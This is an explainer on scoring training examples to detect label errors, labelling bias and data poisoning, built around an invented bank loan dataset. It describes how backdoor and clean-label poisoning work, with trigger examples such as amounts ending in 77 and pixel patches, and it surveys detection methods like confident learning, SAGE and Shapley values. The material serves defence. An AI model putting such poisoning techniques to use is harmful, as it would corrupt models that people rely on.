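# Data quality estimation for finding biased or manipulated training data

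## What data quality estimation is and what it looks for

Data quality estimation is the practice of scoring a machine-learning model's training examples to find out which help the model and which harm it. A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples, rather than following hand-written rules, to make predictions about new cases. Mistakes in the examples can therefore cause mistakes in the predictions. Training sets now contain millions or billions of items, many of them copied from the open web, and nobody can read them all. Developers therefore want a score that a computer can calculate for each item, so that they can find the items that are probably harmful.

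The term "quality" predates machine learning. In *Data Quality Awareness*, Dong, Sahri and Palpanas (June 2026) trace it from ordinary databases onwards and define it as "fitness for use". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning*, prefer "fit for purpose" and list a dozen measures of it, including correctness, duplication and unbiasedness. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) define quality more narrowly, as how well a model performs after training on the data, regardless of how the data look. This narrower sense matters most in a search for bad data, because planted records can't be reliably told from harmless ones by how clean they look.

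### A small loan data set

Take an invented bank that wants a model to sort loan applications into good and bad risks. It has 1,000 old applications, each with the verdict of the loan officer who handled it. Each application is a *training example*, and the verdict is its *label*. Five of the thousand might look like this:

| Row | Income | Debts | District | Amount asked | Officer's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
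| 1 | 52,000 | 4,000 | North | 10,000 | good risk |
| 2 | 51,000 | 4,500 | North | 10,000 | bad risk |
| 3 | 53,000 | 4,000 | South | 10,000 | bad risk |
| 4 | 14,000 | 30,000 | North | 10,077 | good risk |
| 5 | 52,500 | 3,500 | North | 9,077 | good risk |

Row 1 is correct. Row 2 has nearly identical finances but the opposite label, because a clerk hit the wrong key. Random errors like this fall anywhere in the file and push the model in no particular direction, so a large number of correct rows will mostly outweigh them.

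The label in row 3 comes from an officer who marks down people from the South district. If that officer handled every South application, the model will learn to mark down South applicants as readily as it learns that debt is risky. This is *labelling bias*, in which the errors follow a pattern, and adding more rows from the same officer only strengthens that pattern.

Rows 4 and 5 are *poisoned examples*. A dishonest broker slipped them into the records, each with an amount ending in 77, so that the model would learn to associate that ending with good borrowers. The broker's clients can later get a loan by asking for an amount such as 20,077.

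To compare rows, a computer turns each one into a list of numbers and treats the list as a point in a *feature space*, where nearby points stand for similar examples. For loans, the columns are nearly enough to serve as the list. For photographs or text, the raw numbers are a poor measure of similarity, so researchers usually take the list from an inner layer of a neural network, a model built from stacked layers of simple calculations. The choice of space determines what an estimator can find. For example, in a space that rounds amounts to the nearest thousand, row 5 looks like an ordinary good customer.

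The estimator then gives each row a number, called its *quality score*. Many estimators also need a *trusted reference set*, a small collection of examples that the developer assumes are correct. The bank might have two senior officers independently review a hundred applications, and then judge the other nine hundred against those.

### Kinds of poisoning

The broker's plan is one of several kinds of poisoning attack, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse. In 2008, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few chosen inputs, such as one person's application. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the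 *trigger*. The broker's trigger is the 77. The first backdoor attack, BadNets in 2017, used a small patch in the corner of a picture as its trigger.

Attackers also differ in what they alter. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes to the label, to the input, and to both, and puts most backdoors in the last group. Row 4 belongs there and is an example of *dirty-label* poisoning, since the broker added the trigger and attached a false label. Row 5 is *clean-label*: the applicant really is a good risk, and the broker changed only the amount. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) explains why an attacker might choose a clean-label attack. A hateful tweet with the label "no hate speech" looks wrong to anyone who reads it, whereas a clean-label attack starts from a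 harmless tweet. But because the rest of that tweet already fits its label, the model relies less on the trigger, and NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples. Clean-label attacks are also more realistic in some fields, because the attacker doesn't control the label. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software assigns the label.

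Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared a degradation attack with a backdoor on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 90.1% to 83.0%. For the backdoor, they stamped a three-by-three-pixel white square onto 5% of the training images and relabelled those images as zeros. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 90.1%, but the model classified 98.6% of the images with the square as zeros. Across two data sets, three types of classifier and three poisoning rates, the backdoor's success rate never fell below 96.7%.

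These are crude attacks (400 stamped images out of 8,000 is a lot), but they show why a developer cannot rely on an accuracy test to reveal a backdoor. An accuracy test can also miss wrong labels. Khan and Abusaqer's random forest, a classifier that pools many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when a fifth of its labels were wrong. Random label flipping is indistinguishable from very careless data entry, so a method that finds typing errors should find it too, without any assumptions about the attacker.

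### The usual procedure

With most estimators, the developer picks a feature space or trains a model, scores every example, chooses a cut-off, and acts on the examples that fall on the wrong side of it.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, provide a compact case. They wanted to find 500 clean-label poisons in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs. They first trained a network on a separate image collection, so that pictures of the same kind of thing landed close together in its feature space. They then took a small number of training images that an inspector had verified, with a verdict $g_j$ of 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean, and scored every other image $i$ by a weighted vote:

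$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $\text{sim}(i,j)$ measures how closely the two images' feature vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ sets how much the nearest verified images dominate the vote. A score near 1 means the image is close to known poisons in feature space. Against attacks that use no trigger, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisons while discarding less than 2% of the data.

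Deletion is the simplest response to a flagged example, but it loses data. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* page warns that detectors also catch legitimate examples that are merely unusual. In the bank's case, deleting every mislabelled South applicant would leave the model with even less evidence about South. Relabelling keeps the row and would repair rows 2, 3 and 4, but it does nothing for row 5, where the label is already right. Down-weighting makes a doubtful example count for less in training, which is a compromise between keeping and deleting it. The developer can also send flagged rows to a person, which may be the best option for loan files. Human review is a weak defence against clean-label images, however. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons whose labels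 the attacker had left alone.

Han and colleagues judge a cleaned data set by three criteria: the attack should fail, a model trained on the cleaned data should be nearly as accurate as one trained on untouched data, and the developer should have discarded little. Any one of these is easy to meet by giving up another. For example, a developer can stop the attack by deleting nearly all the data.

### Measuring how well an estimator works

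Suppose that 50 of the bank's 1,000 rows are bad and that an estimator flags 80 rows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rows | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound rows | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The *true positive rate*, or *recall*, is the share of bad rows that the estimator flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of sound rows that it flags by mistake, here 40 of 950, or 4.2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged rows that are bad, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Sound rows outnumber bad ones nineteen to one, so even this low false positive rate yields as many false alarms as hits. In the CIFAR-10 result above, if Han and colleagues discarded just under 1,000 images to catch 480 poisons, their false positive rate was about 1% and their precision about 48%.

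A single recall figure also doesn't show which kinds of bad rows were missed. Suppose the bank's 50 bad rows are 20 slips, 20 biased labels and 10 planted rows. An estimator that finds all the slips and biased labels but none of the planted rows still has 80% recall.

AUROC and AUPRC judge the whole ranking before anyone picks a cut-off. AUROC is the chance that a random bad example ranks as more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC averages precision as recall climbs from 0 to 1. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two in a form that makes the difference plain. Let $t$ be the suspicion score of a randomly chosen bad example, and let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the false positive rate with the cut-off at that score:

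$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{sound})\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

AUPRC divides each false positive rate by the share of the file that scores above the cut-off. That share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there lower AUPRC a lot. At the bank's cut-off, the expression gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.042 / 0.08, which is the 50% precision from the table. For an estimator that guesses, the ratio of the false positive rate to the share above the cut-off is always 1, so AUPRC equals the share of bad rows, 0.05. An AUPRC of 0.4 is eight times what guessing would achieve, even if it looks low next to an AUROC.

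McDermott and colleagues argue that the decision to use AUPRC should depend on which mistakes do the most harm, and not, as is commonly advised, on whether bad examples are rare. *Resolving power* (2023) points out that when two estimators' curves cross, AUPRC favours the one that does better at low false positive rates. This suits a developer with a small *removal budget*, who can delete only the top of the list. It is less suitable for a developer worried about backdoors, because the most harmful mistake there is to rank a poisoned example so low that it stays in the data. McDermott and colleagues also prove that AUPRC can favour improvements in whichever subgroup has more positives. If bad labels were common in South and rare in North, a bank that tuned its estimator by AUPRC might improve detection in South and neglect North.

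Two further measures apply to the model after cleaning and retraining. *Clean accuracy* is the share of untampered test inputs that the model gets right. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Khan and Abusaqer compute this rate only on inputs whose true class differs from the attacker's target, because if the target is zero, a model that reads a real zero as a zero is correct whether or not the attack worked.

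### Whether a single example has a quality

Scoring each row separately assumes that a row has a quality of its own, which Sang Michael Xie disputes in *What is data quality?* (November 2024). If the highest-scoring document on the web has a million copies, a developer who selects the million best documents gets that one document a million times. Removing duplicates fixes this case, as Xie grants, but the scores still don't account for how examples combine.

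Scoring whole data sets would capture the combination, but Xie thinks this goes too far, because the score depends on which examples happened to get into the sample. Xie therefore assigns quality to the process that generates the data, and measures it by how well a model trained on the output does the tasks people want it for, with the model, training method and computing budget held fixed. On this view, quality belongs to the bank's forms and officers rather than to row 3 by itself. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating a classifier, its training data and the data people apply it to as parts of one system.

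Adding up the values of individual examples can overvalue a dataset that contains duplicates. *DU-Shapley* (2023) gives a toy case with two examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where a model is worth 1 if it trained on both and 0 otherwise. One seller offers $\{x_2\}$ and another offers $\{x_2, x_2\}$. Adding up values per example makes the second offer worth twice the first, though both are equally useful to the model. The order of training also matters. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training in two stages on identical bundles of data, where the first bundle adds five units of performance and the second adds one. A Shapley value, which averages an item's contribution over every possible order, would credit each bundle with three units if the second could also have added five on its own.

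The simplest score measures how much performance changes when you delete one example, but it can miss poisoned data. If a training set contains two copies of an example and the second adds nothing, deleting either copy changes nothing, so both score zero. Likewise, nine of the broker's ten planted examples may be enough to keep the backdoor working, so each one looks harmless when the bank deletes it alone.

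In an experiment that bears on the two views, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on a range of candidate data sets in six subject areas and checked which of 18 measures predicted the results. Most of the measures score individual examples and take the average. Their own measure compares the distribution of a whole data set with that of a sample from the target subject. It had the strongest correlation with the results in four of the six areas and was the only one to exceed 0.70 in all three of mathematics, science and medicine. The correlations for several older measures changed sign from one setting to another, so using those measures to choose data would sometimes have meant choosing the worse data. No measure did well in finance and law.

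This comparison supports Xie mainly on the point that quality is relative to a use. It is weaker evidence on whether quality can belong to single examples, because the winning measure had a sample of the target subject to work from and the per-example scorers did not. Some of the losing measures, such as those of a data set's diversity, also look at the whole set. Liang and colleagues left out LESS, which scores single examples by their effect on a chosen task, partly because it takes a lot of computation and partly because it requires a known task.

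The objection also matters less when a developer is looking for bad data than when they are looking for the best data. Xie's million copies are a problem for someone who picks from the top of the list, but a developer who removes poison works from the bottom and can ignore the order of the good examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly reports that the filters developers train to recognise high-quality text help because they remove bad documents, and that the remaining documents do not particularly resemble the high-quality set. Random slips and planted data are faults in individual rows, since someone mistyped or inserted those particular rows. Xie's objection is stronger for bias. An officer might defend the verdict in row 3 on its own, and the fault shows only when one compares the South rows with the North ones.

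### What the scores take for granted

All these methods need bad data to differ measurably from a reference the developer trusts. NIST says that poisoned samples typically differ from those the attacker does not control. It adds that cleaning works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. An attacker who knows the detector can also try to make the poisoned samples differ less.

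The standard for judging data may be a trusted reference set, a test of accuracy, or the majority of the data. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) uses no clean set and relies on neighbouring data points instead. It trains a small model on the doubtful data itself, then measures how often neighbouring faces in feature space are labelled with the same name and how complex the whole set of points is.

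A trusted set is safer only if it is itself free of poisoned and biased data. Han and colleagues list defences that need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 verified images, and they cite tests of five such defences in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. One detector did worse than random selection when a single image among 100 was bad. Bias can be harder to notice. If the bank's senior officers share the junior officer's view of South, the hundred applications they reviewed will agree with row 3, and the estimator will give that row a good score.

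## Labels that disagree with similar examples

A developer who has no trusted reference set can still check each label against the rest of the data. Row 2 of the bank's file looks suspicious because applicants with nearly the same income and debts are labelled good risks. The check works only if similar inputs should usually have the same label and most of the existing labels are right. Methods based on this idea differ mainly in how they measure similarity.

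### Neighbours and class averages

The simplest method finds the $k$ training examples nearest to example $i$ in feature space and computes the share of them with a different label:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j \neq y_i]$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours, $y$ is a label, and the bracket is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. If 14 of the 20 rows nearest to row 2 are labelled good risks, row 2's score is 14/20 = 0.7, and a cut-off of 0.5 flags it.

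With two classes, this rule is a majority vote. With more classes, it is stricter, because it can flag an example even when its label is the most common one nearby. For instance, the 14 neighbours with other labels could be spread over seven classes, two in each, while six neighbours share the example's label. Deep k-NN, a poisoning defence that Han and colleagues compared with their own, is more lenient and flags an example only if some other label is the most common among its neighbours.

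A faster method averages the feature vectors of each class and flags an example that lies closer to another class's average than to its own. It compares each example with one average per class, with no search for neighbours. It works badly for a class made up of several distinct groups. If the bank's good risks are mostly young professionals and pensioners, their average is a middle-aged applicant who resembles neither group.

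### Loss and the course of training

Training a classifier also compares similar examples, though less directly, because the model learns from all of them which label to predict. The *loss* of an example is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its label, so a high loss suggests that the label is wrong. A label with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.05 has a loss of about 3.

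A large neural network eventually memorizes its wrong labels, which makes them harder to detect. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this effect on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had got 40% of the labels wrong. After two passes through the data, ranking by loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.98. After forty passes, the network had fitted 99% of the wrong labels and the AUROC had fallen to 0.76. A neighbour vote in the network's own feature space also failed after forty passes. It estimated the share of wrong labels at 9%, compared with 45% after two passes and a true share of 39%. By then the network had moved most of the mislabelled pictures close to pictures of the class they were wrongly assigned to.

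One remedy is to keep a record of the whole course of training. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) starts from the raw scores, or logits, that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. The margin is the score of the given label minus the highest score of any other class, and the area under the margin is its average over all $T$ passes:

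$$\text{AUM}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z^t_{y_i}(x_i) - \max_{c \neq y_i} z^t_c(x_i)\Big)$$

Suppose the margins of row 2 over four training passes are −2, −1.5, −0.5 and 1. By the last pass the model has fitted the false label, so the loss no longer looks unusual. The average margin is still negative, at −0.75, because the model scored another label higher in the first three passes. To set a cut-off, the developer adds fake examples that behave in training like mislabelled ones, and treats any example with a similar or lower average as mislabelled.

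Dataset cartography averages the probability of the given label in the same way, and tracks how much that probability varies. Examples with a steadily high probability are "easy", those with a steadily low one are "hard", and those whose probability varies widely are "ambiguous". Mislabelled examples tend to be in the hard group. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) applies the idea to models that combine many small decision trees, which suit tables like the bank's, by averaging over the trees. *TRIAGE* (Seedat, Qian and colleagues, 2023) extends it to numeric labels, such as house prices, by estimating the probability that the true value is at or below the model's prediction. If this probability stays close to 0 throughout training, the model keeps predicting too low for that example, and if it stays close to 1, the model keeps predicting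 too high.

A developer who takes over a finished model may have no record of its training. Li and colleagues address this case with the gradient, the list of changes to a network's parameters that would reduce its error on one example. Fitting a wrong label makes these changes smaller but largely preserves their pattern. The method compares the pattern with the average pattern of each class, relabels the example as the closest other class, and flags it if the new label fits better than the old one. Its AUROC on the fully trained network was 0.965, against 0.76 for the loss. It did much worse on text, averaging 0.72 over nine settings, though every other score taken from the finished model was below 0.6.

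### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) avoids memorisation by checking each label with a model that was not trained on it. The developer splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three, predicts the labels of the fourth, and repeats until every example has an *out-of-sample* probability for each class.

The next step sets a threshold for each class. For class $j$ it is the average probability of $j$ among the $n_j$ examples that carry label $j$:

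$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i = j} \hat{p}(j \mid x_i)$$

A class to which the model always gives high probabilities gets a high threshold, so the model's overconfidence about that class doesn't cause the method to assign it examples that belong elsewhere. An example's likely label is the most probable class among those whose probabilities reach their thresholds. If no class reaches its threshold, the method leaves the example out of the count.

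Say the bank's thresholds are 0.8 for good risks and 0.7 for bad ones. A row with the label "bad risk" and a probability of 0.85 for "good" counts as a likely good risk. A row with 0.75 for "good" and 0.25 for "bad" counts as neither. With invented figures, the 1,000 applications might give this table:

| Given label | Likely good | Likely bad | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good risk | 480 | 20 | 100 | 600 |
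| Bad risk | 30 | 270 | 100 | 400 |

The method then scales the counts in each line up to the total number of rows with that label. It estimates that 600 × 20/500 = 24 of the 600 rows labeled "good" are mislabeled, as are 400 × 30/300 = 40 of the 400 rows labeled "bad". The estimated error rate is 6.4%. The bank can remove either the 50 rows in the two cells where the labels differ, or the 24 "good" rows and 40 "bad" rows whose given labels have the lowest probability.

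Northcutt and colleagues prove that this method finds exactly the mislabelled examples if the model's probabilities are close enough to the true ones and each label is more likely on examples of its own class than on examples of any other class. The proof also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class. Labelling bias violates that assumption, because the officer who handled row 3 makes errors that depend on the district.

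In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels switched artificially, the method found 86–88% of the wrong labels, and 67–70% of the labels it flagged were in fact wrong. But it works well only when most labels are correct. When 70% were wrong, a network trained on the cleaned data reached only 32–42% accuracy, compared with about 91% when 20% were wrong.

The table shows which classes get mixed up. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the method counted 645 pictures labelled "projectile" that were probably missiles, and it found two classes both named "maillot".

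### What people found when they checked the flags

Natural label errors are harder to find than artificial ones because people tend to confuse classes that look alike, and models do too. In Li and colleagues' fully trained networks, ranking examples by loss detected wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.93 when 20% of the labels were wrong at random, but 0.84 when annotators had mislabeled about 17%.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran confident learning on ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% and could be higher, because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

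Later audits checked every label, so they can also show which errors the methods miss. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators go through all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with suggestions from several models. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used their corrections to evaluate a simple detector, which ranks images by the average probability that 66 classifiers give to the original label. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label and found 10.5% of them wrong. Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages with eleven models.

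*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flags exam-style cybersecurity questions where most models' answers differ from the official one. A language model with access to authoritative sources judged 998 of these flags, and two people checked 50 of its verdicts.

| Audit | Data | Flags confirmed as wrong labels | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet training images | 58% of a sample of 500 | not measured |
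| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Ten test sets | 51% on average | not measured |
| Guo | ImageNet validation images | 58% | about 20% |
| Larson and Leach | Scanned documents | 40–57% | 10–23% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | Cybersecurity questions | 24% | not measured |

The 58% in the first line is generous because it includes pictures with several valid labels and classes that overlap. The 51% average also covers a wide range. In the 2021 audit, people confirmed 90% of the flags in AudioSet, a set of sound clips, but only 15% in MNIST. Even in MNIST, a flagged digit was about a hundred times more likely to be wrong than one picked at random, because the audit found errors in only 0.15% of the set. Working from a list of flagged examples will save reviewers a lot of time, but deleting everything on it will throw away many good ones.

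The last column matters more for anyone who wants a clean data set. Guo's detector flags only the lowest-ranked 3.8% of images, so it could not have caught every error, but the low figures for the scanned documents come from confident learning's own default settings. The most accurate of the eleven models found the smallest share of errors, 10.5%. The results for ImageNet are similar. The 2021 audit confirmed errors in 2,916 validation images, or 5.8%, including 597 that showed both the object named by the given label and the one named by the suggested label, but Volkov and colleagues put the share of incorrect labels at about 12%.

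### Rare, ambiguous and uniformly wrong examples

A rare but correct example looks much like an error. Suppose a retired farmer with a tiny income and valuable land applies to the bank and is correctly labelled "good risk". The nearest rows are low earners labelled "bad risk", so the farmer's row gets a high neighbour score and is flagged. Its loss is also high, and dataset cartography puts it in the hard group with the typing errors. Confident learning avoids flagging the row only if the model is unsure, because a high probability for "bad risk" puts the row in a cell of the table where the given and predicted labels disagree. The false alarms in the 2021 audit included images of a sewing machine cropped to a small part and an aeroplane seen from inside its cockpit.

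Guo's data give some idea of how often this happens. All 66 classifiers got the same 1,892 validation images wrong. Of the 1,833 that can be checked against Volkov and colleagues' corrections, 61% had a wrong label. Another 11%, about 200 images, had a correct label and a single object that none of the classifiers recognised. These are the rare or difficult pictures that a developer would most want to keep.

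A further 26% of the same images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. A third of all the ImageNet validation images have more than one valid label. The neighbours of an ambiguous example are split between labels, so its score is close to the cut-off and small changes in the feature space decide whether it is flagged. Confident learning may not count it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning reported in CIFAR-10 did not match the images on which people disagree, so its flags can't be used as a list of ambiguous cases. Of these methods, only dataset cartography has a separate group for them. People also find ambiguous images difficult, and two human relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

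Every method that relies on the majority does worst when most labels in a cluster are wrong in the same way. For example, suppose an officer has marked 70% of a group of similar applicants as bad risks when all of them are good. If a row is correctly labelled, about 14 of its 20 neighbours have the other label, so it scores 0.7 and the method flags it. A wrongly labelled row has only about six such neighbours, so it scores 0.3 and isn't flagged. Deleting the flagged rows would leave the group with only false labels. Confident learning fails in the same way, because the model's out-of-sample predictions reproduce the officer's errors.

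The scanned documents contain a real cluster like this. Some pages consist only of a notice that the image is not available online. They belong in none of the 16 categories, but most are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for every one of the 54 such pages in the test set, including the 11 with other labels. A label check would miss the 43 pages wrongly labeled "advertisement" and suggest the same wrong label for the other 11. In a larger example, about 31% of the test pages in the letter category have wrong or unsettled labels, and where the reviewers could supply a correct category, it was usually "memo". Confident learning found 12% of those errors.

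These figures depend on how one distinguishes a letter from a memo. The collection came without definitions, and Larson and Leach wrote theirs afterwards by looking at what each category contained. Some of the 10.5% are therefore errors by a standard that the original labellers never had. But a controlled test by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they changed 40% of the labels in the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 to a fixed similar class, confident learning's AUROC fell to 0.69, compared with 0.97 when 60% of the labels were wrong at random. The gradient method did better on the similar-class errors, at 0.94, but each class in this test still had a majority of correct labels.

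An attacker can create such a cluster deliberately. Row 4, a poor risk that the broker labelled as good, stands out when the bank compares applicants by their finances. But if the bank compares them in the feature space of a model that has learned the trigger, the broker's rows may become neighbours, and row 4 may no longer stand out because their labels all agree.

### Clean-label poisons and SAGE

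Row 5 is a clean-label poison. Its label is correct and matches those of the correctly labelled good risks around it, so its neighbour score is near 0 and its loss is low. The methods described so far will usually miss this kind of poison.

Some clean-label attacks on images produce labels that disagree with those of similar examples. In a feature collision, for example, the attacker alters a picture until a network places it next to a target picture from another class, but leaves its label unchanged. Deep k-NN removes images whose labels disagree with their neighbours' labels. In Han and colleagues' tests with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, it found between 19 and 219 of them on average, depending on the attack, and 46–91% of the images it removed were clean.

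In SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, the vote is on whether an image is poisoned and does not use class labels. The standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has just 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisons. These are too few to train a detector, so SAGE trains only the feature space, using CIFAR-100. There, the network learns to predict the classes of some images from those of others through the same kind of vote. During detection, SAGE removes any image with a score of 0.5 or more.

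SAGE found nearly all the triggerless poisons in CIFAR-10. Of the images it removed, 35–51% were clean, which is a small loss in a dataset of that size. EPIC, another defence, which removes images with isolated gradients, discarded 9,000 to 20,000 images in the same tests. An attack that surrounds its target with poisons in feature space succeeded in 95–100% of trials without a defence and in none after cleaning with SAGE.

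The results for gradient matching, an attack on networks trained from scratch, are harder to interpret. Attack success fell from 75–100% to 5% or less, but accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from about 95% to 90%. Models defended with Deep k-NN lost just as much accuracy after the removal of fewer than 250 images, far too few to explain the loss. The defended and undefended models were probably trained differently, which may also account for some of the fall in attack success.

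The verified set is small, but assembling it can take a lot of work. Poisons made up 1% of the data, so an inspector who draws images at random would have to examine about 200 to find two, and would have to recognise them. The clean images also need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues drew the clean images at random instead, SAGE needed about five verified poisons to find most of the rest, and it removed some 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 for a balanced set.

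SAGE did less well in other settings. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%, but with only 20 trials, that is a drop from six successes to two. Four clean-label backdoors still worked some of the time after cleaning, with success rates of 13–46%, down from 90–94% without a defence.

All of this depends on the unknown poisons resembling the two known ones. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, but each would then be somewhat less effective. They did not test such an attack, or what happens when the images verified as clean include a poison.

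## Contribution to a model's performance

Row 5 of the bank's file has a correct label, so comparing it with similar rows will not expose it. *Data valuation* instead scores each training example by how much it adds to a model's measured performance. The developer trains a model on a set of examples $S$ and tests it on a *validation set*, a trusted reference set kept out of the training data. The test result is the *utility* $U(S)$, which is usually accuracy but can be another measure, such as how equally the model treats two groups. An example with a negative value makes the model worse, so the developer inspects or deletes the lowest-ranked examples.

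### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest value compares a model trained on the whole data set $D$ with one trained on everything except example $i$:

$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}} = U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\})$$

This *leave-one-out* value is close to zero whenever other examples have the same effect on the model, as with the broker's ten planted rows. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. In a small two-dimensional data set, only three points had a nonzero leave-one-out value, and after each point was duplicated, none did.

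*Data Shapley* deals with redundancy by measuring what an example adds to every possible subset of the others. It comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. For $n$ examples:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S)\big]$$

For each subset size, the formula averages the change in accuracy from adding $i$ to subsets of that size, then averages the results over all sizes. This equals the average change in accuracy from adding $i$ when the examples are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

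Take three examples, A, B and C. A model with no data guesses and has an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy is 0.7 with A or B alone and 0.4 with C alone. It is 0.8 with A and B, 0.6 with C and either of the others, and 0.7 with all three. The six orders give these changes:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
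| B, C, A | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.1 |

C is flagged because its value is negative. Leave-one-out uses only the orders in which an example comes last, so it also gives C −0.1, but it gives A and B just 0.1 each because they partly replace each other.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

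- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the total gain from the data, here 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.
- *Symmetry*: two examples that make the same difference to every subset get the same value, as A and B do.
- *Null player*: an example that never changes the utility gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if the utility is a sum of two measures, the values for each measure add up too. A developer can therefore compute values for one validation example at a time and average them.

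These conditions matter most when people are paid for their data. A developer looking for bad data needs only the ranking, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the efficiency condition is unnecessary for that purpose.

Shapley values can be computed exactly only for tiny data sets. The bank's 1,000 rows have $2^{1000}$ subsets, about $10^{301}$, and each would need its own trained model. Zhang and colleagues tried to compute a similar value by brute force for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training, and couldn't finish 30 points in ten hours. Developers can instead estimate Shapley values from a sample of random orders, but a single order of the bank's rows still takes 1,000 training runs. In *A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), leave-one-out and all but one of the Shapley estimators failed to finish within 24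 hours on 10,000 small images.

### Cheaper estimates

The exception was *KNN-Shapley*, which replaces the developer's model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. For one validation applicant, the utility can be the share of the $k$ nearest training rows that have the applicant's label. Adding a row to a subset then does not change the utility if the subset already contains $k$ closer rows. An algorithm can therefore sort the rows by distance and calculate exact Shapley values in nearly linear time. However, these values measure each row's contribution to a nearest-neighbour classifier in some feature space, and the bank may plan to train a different model.

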